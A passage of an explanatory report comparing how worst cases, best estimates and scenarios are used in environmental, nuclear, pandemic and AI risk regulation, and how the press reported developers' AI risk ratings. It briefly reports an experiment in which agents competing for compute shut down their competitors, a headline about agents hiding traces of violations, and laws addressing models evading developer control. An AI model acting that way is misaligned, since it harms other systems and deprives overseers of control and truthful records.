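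The council withdrew the requirement in 1986. The rule that replaced it required agencies to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects by generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible evidence and not pure conjecture. In 1989 the Supreme Court accepted the change in a case about a proposed ski resort. The council withdrew all its regulations in 2025 and left agencies to rely on their own procedures.

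Opponents of projects had gained most from the old rule, because they could sue over a missing worst case and delay a project for years. The new rule helped agencies and developers by ending the open-ended search for worse scenarios, but it also made it easier to leave out dangers that nobody had studied. The herbicide case illustrates this problem. If scientists have done little research on whether a chemical causes cancer, there may be no credible evidence to summarise, and the old rule was meant for that situation.

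### Where the comparison with AI fails

All three changes depended on evidence that AI developers mostly lack. EPA could check its methods against substances with known effects on people, and nuclear engineers had test reactors and records of failed pumps and valves. Touzet and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty about AI to the lack of historical data, outsiders' limited access, and the way developers build models. Engineers know what each part of a reactor is for, whereas AI developers train a model on data and can explain little about how it works.

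In 1986, EPA had an upper bound but no accepted way to produce a central estimate. AI developers have neither, because test scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If developers had to provide a central estimate with upper and lower bounds, as Congress asked EPA to do, their numbers would rest mostly on judgement. Those numbers could still be useful, but reviewers would have much less to check them against.

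Regulators of older technologies also had time to correct their figures. The NRC took 30 years to replace its 1982 estimates, but the Peach Bottom and Surry nuclear plants were still running when it finished. Benzene has not changed since 1986, so regulators could still revise their figures for it. With AI, newer models are often available before a careful study of the earlier ones is finished.

The remaining difference from frontier AI is who writes the assessment. EPA publishes the estimates for drinking water but does not sell it. Nuclear plant owners calculate their own accident probabilities, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that the NRC set no minimum standards for this and that owners of almost identical plants reported very different results as a consequence. But the NRC can refuse a licence or shut a plant down. Agencies that wrote environmental statements about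 their own projects were closer to the position of AI developers, but their opponents could take them to court.

Touzet and colleagues outline a similar division of labour for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This kind of check matters more for best estimates than for fixed cautious assumptions. An outsider can easily see whether an engineer added the required 20% to the heat of the fuel, but checking whether a simulation is realistic requires data, expertise and the authority to reject it. The NRC had all three when it let plant owners change methods in 1988.

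## What do AI laws and government risk assessments ask for?

The UK government keeps a list of the emergencies it thinks most worth preparing for, from floods to attacks with biological weapons. The *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of this list. For each sudden emergency, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario and then estimate its probability.

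### How the UK register works

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials leave highly unlikely extremes out of the scenario, and experts from industry, charities and universities review it. Officials then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

They consider accidents and natural hazards over five years but deliberate attacks over two, because those threats change faster. The same score therefore implies a different yearly chance for an attack than for an accident or natural hazard. The last two columns show these yearly chances, assuming the chance is the same every year.

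| Likelihood score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, accident or hazard | Yearly chance, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |

The score describes the chance of the scenario, not of the hazard as a whole. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which uses a similar method, says that its scenarios do not predict the most likely outcome. Multiplying a scenario's likelihood by its impact therefore doesn't give the hazard's expected harm. Suppose a river has a 30% chance of a flood that costs £100 million, a 5% chance of one that costs £1 billion and a 1% chance of the reasonable worst case, which costs £5 billion. The expected cost is £130 million, but the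 worst case accounts for only £50 million of it.

The scenario is not an upper bound either. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the register assumes that half the population falls ill and gives this a 5–25% chance within five years. The guide says the share who fall ill could be higher or lower.

The UK government treats AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or the way of life. It assesses chronic risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them by a different method. In the register, AI appears as something that makes other risks worse. For example, it can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

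In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the government keeps all its scenarios under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in the register's July edition. They include cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control over AI.

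Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual effects, such as those on jobs. It also does little harm to emergency planning when AI causes a familiar kind of disaster, since a hospital needs the same beds whether or not an AI model helped design the pathogen. But planners who want to prevent a biological attack need to know how it might begin. And if AI caused a sudden emergency of a new kind, they would have no scenario to prepare for.

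### The pandemic between two scenarios

Before Covid-19, the UK's risk assessments contained just two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. These are the 2019 versions, from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*.

| | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Illnesses and injuries | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumed response | No countermeasures | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

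Covid-19's death toll fell between those of the two scenarios. Even with lockdowns and vaccines, the UK had more than 208,000 excess deaths by May 2023, according to the BBC. That is about a thousand times the toll in the smaller scenario and a quarter of the toll in the larger one.

UK officials had considered a high enough death toll, but they assumed that influenza could stand in for every pandemic and that any other new disease would behave like SARS, which caused a limited outbreak in 2002–03. They had no scenario for a disease that spreads as widely as influenza but that testing, tracing and isolation could slow, so they gave too little thought to the equipment and staff these measures would need. The Inquiry called the omission a "fundamental error", because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

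Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, that her staff lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities to events. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and less emphasis on likelihood, which is hard to judge, and the Inquiry agreed.

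Planners can address Hammond's concern about capacity more easily if they add a scenario only when it would change their preparations. One coronavirus scenario might have led them to build a large contact tracing system, which ten influenza scenarios with different death tolls would not have done.

Knowing the worst case did not make the UK's governments act quickly either. By February 2020 all four knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case, yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report* calls February "a lost month". Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* recounts an explanation from Mark Sedwill, then the UK's most senior civil servant, who said the government had concentrated on how likely the worst case was and not enough on what was likely to happen. Ministers can put off acting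 on a worst case that seems remote, so they also needed a forecast of where the epidemic was heading.

The UK government agreed that it should not base its planning on one scenario alone. In the summer of 2025, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the Inquiry's first recommendation as closed, but not the one on risk assessment. The 2026 register, which has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, still relies on reasonable worst cases.

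### The charts of October 2020

On 30 July 2020 SAGE, the group of scientists that advises UK ministers in emergencies, agreed a reasonable worst case to help local planners prepare for winter. The Spectator published the leaked document and noted that it was not meant as a prediction.

City AM's *Covid-19 now spreading faster than worst case scenario, Sage warns* reports an official estimate that England had 43,000 to 74,000 new infections a day by mid-October, while the worst-case scenario had assumed 12,000 to 13,000. A local planner who had treated the scenario as an upper bound would have underestimated daily infections by a factor of three to six.

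Modellers were drafting a new scenario when Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England on 31 October 2020. At his press conference, the government's scientific advisers showed the draft curves, the highest of which reached about 4,000 deaths a day. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that the curves were deliberately pessimistic. They assumed that each infected person would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others and that local restrictions would have minimal effect. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) labelled the curves, in capital letters, as scenarios and "not predictions or forecasts".

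Critics checked them as forecasts anyway. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the values for 1 November off the chart. The four models showed about 1,000, 486, 266 and 234 deaths that day. The recorded average was just over 200, so two of the four were close. This was a reasonable check of the early part of the curves, since they were three weeks old and assumed no change in policy. Nobody could check the peak of 4,000, because the lockdown changed the conditions it depended on. The UK's highest daily death toll, counted from death certificates, was 1,490 in January 2021.

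The advisers' other slides, which projected recent trends six weeks ahead, were better evidence for a lockdown. Hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days, and Ferguson said the second wave would exceed the first without further action. These projections also contained an error. According to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*, the government later cut the top of the projected range for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000, but maintained that the error did not affect the conclusions.

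The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* criticises Johnson for referring to the reasonable worst case when the government had not published the data and assumptions behind it. The regulator asked governments to publish a model's results, methods and main assumptions as soon as they mention it in public. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, agreed that timely publication was important.

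The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* concludes that ministers did not understand the difference between forecasts, which predict what will happen, and scenarios, which explore what would happen if certain assumptions held. The modellers then took the blame when events did not match their scenarios. The report recommends training decision-makers in how models work. SAGE, which advised ministers, stated its confidence only occasionally, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that SAGE should have stated it from the beginning.

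### The EU Code of Practice

AI laws mostly leave these choices to developers. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include loss of control, cyberattacks, and help with chemical or biological weapons. From August 2026, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover.

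Developers who sign the Code have to produce all three kinds of statement. For each systemic risk, they write scenarios, "estimate the probability and severity of harm", and then decide whether the risk is acceptable after "incorporating a safety margin". They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable.

The estimate can be a best guess. The Code accepts a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", and it does not specify whether the developer should report the most-likely value, the median or the expected value.

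The safety margin makes the final decision more like a comparison with an upper bound. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk.

Suppose the developer in the first worked example decides to accept a catastrophe rate of up to 1 in 1,000 per year. Its median estimate is 1 in 10,000. If it multiplies this by five as a safety margin, it gets 1 in 2,000 and may proceed. If it wants to be 95% sure, it has to multiply by 30, which gives 3 in 1,000, and it may not proceed. Either margin could look "appropriate", the word the Code uses, to somebody who saw only that one.

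The developer also has to justify the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Officials can therefore challenge a small margin. Developers also choose their own safety margins under company frameworks, but they usually don't have to justify the choice to anyone outside the company.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates developers' disclosures more than their conduct. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also give California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

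The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe severity. Only "foreseeable" and "material" concern likelihood, and the law gives no number for either. A developer could hardly call a 10% chance immaterial, but a court might have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material. "Foreseeable" also suggests that a risk must have a credible scenario, so a developer may not have to report a risk it cannot describe, even if it cannot rule that risk out.

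California's severity threshold is far below the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework, but it applies to each incident separately, so a model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of 100 incidents would not reach it.

SB 53's disclosure rules only require a developer to follow its own framework and summarise what it found, so a best guess, an upper bound or a scenario could each satisfy them. The rule on false statements is stricter, and bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models unless they made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

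The word "misleading" matters because a true figure can mislead, as the most-likely rate in the first worked example would. If the developer published only that rate, knowing that the expected rate was 600 times as high, it would struggle to argue that the announcement was reasonable. The developer would be much safer if it labeled the figure as a most-likely value and also published the upper bound.

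The rule could also encourage vagueness, because the state would find it difficult to prove that a risk rating of "low" was false, whereas critics can test a published probability. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem, since an honest estimate that turns out wrong should not break the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

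### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

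The word "unreasonable" would probably have required something close to an expected value. In negligence cases, American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm's probability multiplied by its size, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. By that test, the developer in the earlier example should buy its $50 million safeguard, but refusing it would look reasonable if the court used the most-likely rate.

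Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law has no ban on unreasonable risk and largely follows SB 53, so developers can likewise give a best guess, a bound or a scenario. They have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the state is creating an office to oversee developers.

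So neither state stops a developer from releasing a model that it openly rates as dangerous, provided it follows its own framework. Supporters of disclosure rules expect publicity, investors and lawsuits to discourage such releases. Disclosure also gives legislators evidence they can use to write stricter rules later. But all of this may come after a release that can't be reversed.

### Who has to prove what

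A law that lets the government block a model must specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

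By contrast, the first version of California's SB 1047, from February 2024, imposed much stricter rules on a developer unless it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin. A best guess that the model was probably safe would not have been enough. Legislators later weakened this to a duty to take reasonable care, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

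Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model could help attackers kill thousands of people and, if it could, a 5% chance each year that somebody would use it to do so. The overall chance of an attack would then be 1% a year. Under the first version of SB 1047, the developer could not have ruled out that the model had this capability. Under Anthropic's draft, the result would depend on how a judge interpreted the wording. A 1% yearly chance of mass death is a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense, but few people would call the attack imminent.

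The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody has tested a model properly, a government that has to prove danger will fail, and so will a developer that has to prove safety. When both sides agree on the probability of harm, the standard of proof matters more. Waiting to act until harm is more likely than not, as a court might, is hard to justify when thousands of people could die.

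The main reason to put the burden of proof on government is that developers cannot prove their product will never cause harm. An official who wanted to refuse permission could always ask for another test. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for disasters but rarely notices the benefits lost when they delay a product. A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary decisions, and small companies from costs that only the largest can afford.

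However, developers have most of the evidence and choose which tests to run, so a government that had to prove imminent danger would depend on what they disclosed. A developer could strengthen its legal position by testing less thoroughly. Requiring the danger to be "imminent" also works poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the time to prevent misuse is before release, when an attack may still be years away. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, but they can measure harm directly in trials, which AI developers cannot do for a biological attack.

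A law could also divide the burden of proof. The government might have to show that a danger is credible, for instance by showing that a model passed certain tests, without having to prove that a catastrophe was coming. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate, but only for dangers the government had shown to be credible.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also need a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. More than 30 nations supported it, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

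The report describes several paths for AI progress to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its current speed, or accelerate greatly if AI speeds up AI research. The report does not identify a most likely path, so a government can use it to check whether its plans would work on each path, but not to calculate an expected value.

They also report disagreements among experts without resolving them. On loss of control, they report that some experts consider catastrophic outcomes implausible, while others think them likely enough to need serious attention. Averaging these opinions would suggest a moderate risk, which is not what either group believes.

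SAGE instead gave ministers a single agreed view during the pandemic. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in its modelling group, complained to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this left out minority opinions and gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, replied that ministers who heard several opinions would have asked which scientist to believe. The Inquiry thought the agreed view had worked well on balance, but that the minutes should have recorded how confident SAGE was and why it was uncertain.

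Van-Tam's argument is strongest when ministers have to decide within days. The International AI Safety Report recommends no particular policy, so its contributors have less reason to resolve their disagreements. The report notes that several companies took precautions in 2025 against dangers they could not rule out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

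## How does each kind of figure affect credibility, and how does politics bend it?

Scientists and officials often don't say how uncertain they are because they expect people to trust them less for admitting it. Experiments suggest they lose very little trust if they state the uncertainty in numbers, and rather more if they state it vaguely.

### Ranges and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a note that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

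| What people read | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the report's writers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable because the number is uncertain.

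Adding only the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty either. In an experiment with immigration figures, which are more contested, people hostile to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but a range affected them no differently from anyone else. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, some with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

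*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A range again lowered trust in the number slightly but did not change trust in the source.

### False alarms

A developer that acts on what it cannot rule out will sometimes take precautions against a danger that isn't there. Weather forecasters have the same problem. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, studied 354 students who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was above 20%.

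Most students got advice from a computer, which recommended salting at a different chance of frost for each group. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Average trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
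| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

False alarms reduced trust. Students whose computer advised salting at 10% trusted it about 0.3 standard deviations less than those whose computer advised salting only at 20%. But greater trust did not always lead students to follow the advice more often. The 40% group trusted its advice the most, yet its decisions matched the advice no more often than the decisions of students who had never seen it.

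Half of the students with advice also saw the probability of frost, and this helped more than reducing false alarms (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*). Among students whose advice used a 20% threshold, seeing the probability cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. They also followed the advice more often, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Raising the threshold to 30% instead cut the cost only to $1,033, a difference that could easily have been chance.

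### Words without numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as a probability above 90% for "very likely". The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries how they interpreted sentences containing these words. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of people who read the most extreme terms as the IPCC intended.

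Even then, only 40% of people gave answers that matched the IPCC's definitions, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu suspected that some people could not keep their own opinions about the climate out of their answers.

People tend to read words for extreme probabilities as closer to 50% than the writer meant, so a "very likely" danger sounds less alarming than intended and a "very unlikely" one less reassuring. Anthropic has published no numbers for "low" and "very low", so nobody can tell whether readers are misinterpreting them. Adopting the IPCC's scale would not help much, because its "very unlikely" covers everything below 10%, which includes both a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 1 in a million chance.

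### What may not carry over to AI

None of these experiments tested statements about catastrophic AI risk. *Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, concludes from the work of van der Bles and colleagues that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is probably good advice for AI developers too, but unlike civil servants reporting unemployment, they stand to gain from a low figure because they sell the product they are assessing. Readers might see a wide range from a developer as honest or as evasive.

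AI ranges are also much wider than the unemployment ranges in the experiments, the widest of which ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13. In the first worked example, the 5th and 95th percentiles for the yearly rate of catastrophe differ by a factor of 900.

AI alarms may also be false far more often. In LeClerc's most cautious group, 68% of the warnings were false. If a developer took precautions whenever there was a 5% chance of danger, up to 95% of its alarms could be false. The students also found out after every decision whether it had frozen. Anthropic never found out whether Claude Opus 4 had needed its stricter safeguards, so neither the company nor its critics could prove whether the alarm was justified.

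The people in these experiments also saw the whole message. In public, journalists and politicians choose which part of it most people see.

### How the press reported Anthropic's rating

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents. Most of the coverage did not mention the uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributed the change to the incidents alone, and its headline suggests that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous since February. They may have, but greater uncertainty could have raised the rating even if they had not.

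Axios has a fair defence, because an assessor who becomes less sure of a reassuring argument should expect more harm on average. The article also correctly said that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk.

A brief in SC Media (2026), *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, made the opposite error by describing the category as covering "smaller hazards", although Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophe. SiliconANGLE (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, and The Next Web led with the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

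The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explained that Anthropic had cited increased overall uncertainty, but it ran the story with a headline about Anthropic's agents attacking their own kind and hiding the traces of their violations. The headline referred partly to an experiment in which agents solving maths problems had to share limited computing resources, and some shut down their competitors.

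Accounts also differed on why Anthropic was not releasing Model 2, its strongest internal model. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributed the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz considered several explanations plausible, including that the model was too specialised or too dangerous.

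### How the press reported "cannot rule out"

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (7 August) accurately quoted OpenAI's "cannot rule out" in its first sentence, but then called "critical" "a designation that has prompted the company to expand safety testing". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had already placed Astra in that category, which it did only on 1 September.

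OpenAI's actions made this misreading more likely. The company was tightening security and slowing development, as people would expect of a company that had found a dangerous capability. When a framework requires similar precautions whether a company has found a dangerous capability or just cannot rule one out, outsiders cannot tell from the precautions which is the case.

The September coverage also blurred the distinction between capability and risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but the "critical" threshold measures capability. OpenAI believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release the model.

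### Over 10%, and low

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also said the risk from present models was low.

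Both statements can be true, because they cover different things.

| | "Low" | "Over 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The present, with the August report covering events up to 15 July 2026 | The next ten years |
| Systems | Existing models, including Model 2 | Mainly superintelligence that nobody has built yet |
| Whose models | Anthropic's, in its August report | Any developer's |
| Outcome | A catastrophe | The death of all humans |

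Suppose existing models have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe while in use. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years and, if so, a 20% chance that it kills everyone. The risk from superintelligence is then 10%, a thousand times the risk from existing models. If there is a one in four chance that any such superintelligence would be Anthropic's, Anthropic's future models account for 2.5 of those 10 percentage points.

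Hubinger was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, so most of the danger he described lies later in the decade. Spreading the 10% evenly over the decade would therefore overstate the risk for the coming year, putting it at about 1%, which is hard to call low.

The two statements are partly connected, however, because existing models help to build their successors. The August report considers whether misalignment in today's models could spread to later ones. But the public cannot tell from a "low" rating for existing models whether it is safe for Anthropic to continue on its present course. Mowshowitz wanted the company's reports to project the risk from future models too.

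Much of the coverage made the two statements harder to reconcile. The Axios article on the extinction debate did not mention Hubinger's remark about present models. CBS News (2026) used the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The word "could" makes this a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also puts Hubinger's figure beside estimates of other outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has given a 10–20% chance of extinction, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Because these are different events, people who agree about the risks could still give different probabilities.

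Axios suggests that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public takes it as a safety alarm. But a probability already accounts for uncertainty. The public was right to be alarmed if Hubinger meant the figure literally. If he meant only that he could not rule out extinction, he should not have given a number.

### Accusations of understating risk

Coxon accused many AI executives and senior researchers of choosing their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Their companies profit from releasing models, and a developer may also avoid declaring that it has crossed a threshold if doing so would require costly safeguards.

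Mowshowitz expects companies to depart from their thresholds when their own judgment disagrees. He thinks a developer would rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it stayed below the threshold. These decisions might be sensible, but outsiders could not rely on the written rules to predict them.

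Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also reports that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Outside evaluation answers Coxon's charge better than a promise does, provided the evaluators can publish what they find. Mowshowitz criticizes the August report's arguments but credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

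Amodei also rejects comparing AI development to a dice throw with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that people can make the risk very small with the right choices. This is a good argument for making those choices, but an estimate like Hubinger's is still meaningful, because a forecaster can average over what people might do, just as over any other uncertainty. For example, if the risk is 2% with careful development and 20% with careless development, and each is equally likely, the overall risk is 11%.

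### Accusations of exaggerating risk

Others suspect developers of overstating the danger. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people dismissed it as a blunder or as "fear marketing", according to Axios. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful, and Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

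Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The State of AI, a small news site, calls the suspicion that it was one understandable but says it does not fit the details. US law restricts what companies may say publicly before a share sale, so an employee's unscripted remark about extinction creates legal trouble for the company. Hinton had given a similar estimate without a share sale to promote. This is evidence that Hubinger was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

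The other alleged motive is to win regulation that would burden competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its strictest requirements. In 2026 Anthropic drafted a federal bill that critics called too weak. That complaint is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten legislators into strict rules, but a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws could still benefit Anthropic.

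### Officials and the convenient figure

Officials can mislead by removing a caveat as well as by changing a number. In September 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and warned that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", could become the prevailing wisdom. Tony Blair, then prime minister, replied that nobody had lied or invented intelligence, and Butler found no evidence of deliberate distortion. The estimates may have seemed stronger simply because each person who passed them on left out some of the doubt.

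The pandemic charts of October 2020 prompted similar suspicions, although the advisers had labelled them as scenarios. In the debate about AI, a politician who wants to ban superintelligence, as US Senator Bernie Sanders does, has reason to quote Hubinger's "over 10%", while one who opposes regulation has reason to quote his "low".

### What a prospectus is for

In a prospectus, a company describes its business and risks to people who might buy its shares. Investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk, while listing an extra one usually does the company little harm. Companies therefore list many things that "may" or "could" happen, usually without saying how likely they are, so listing a risk is almost no evidence that the company expects it.

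Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied the likely risk disclosure for an AI company, with "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". The State of AI predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would instead describe extinction as a set of regulatory, reputational and legal risks. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was more direct in the real filing, warning that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which is closer to advertising than to a warning.

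Fear of lawsuits can make a prospectus more informative once a risk has become real. In 2023 a US appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic made the kind of change such a ruling encourages when it added to its filings that it had already missed an acceleration in its research.

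## How can one document present both?

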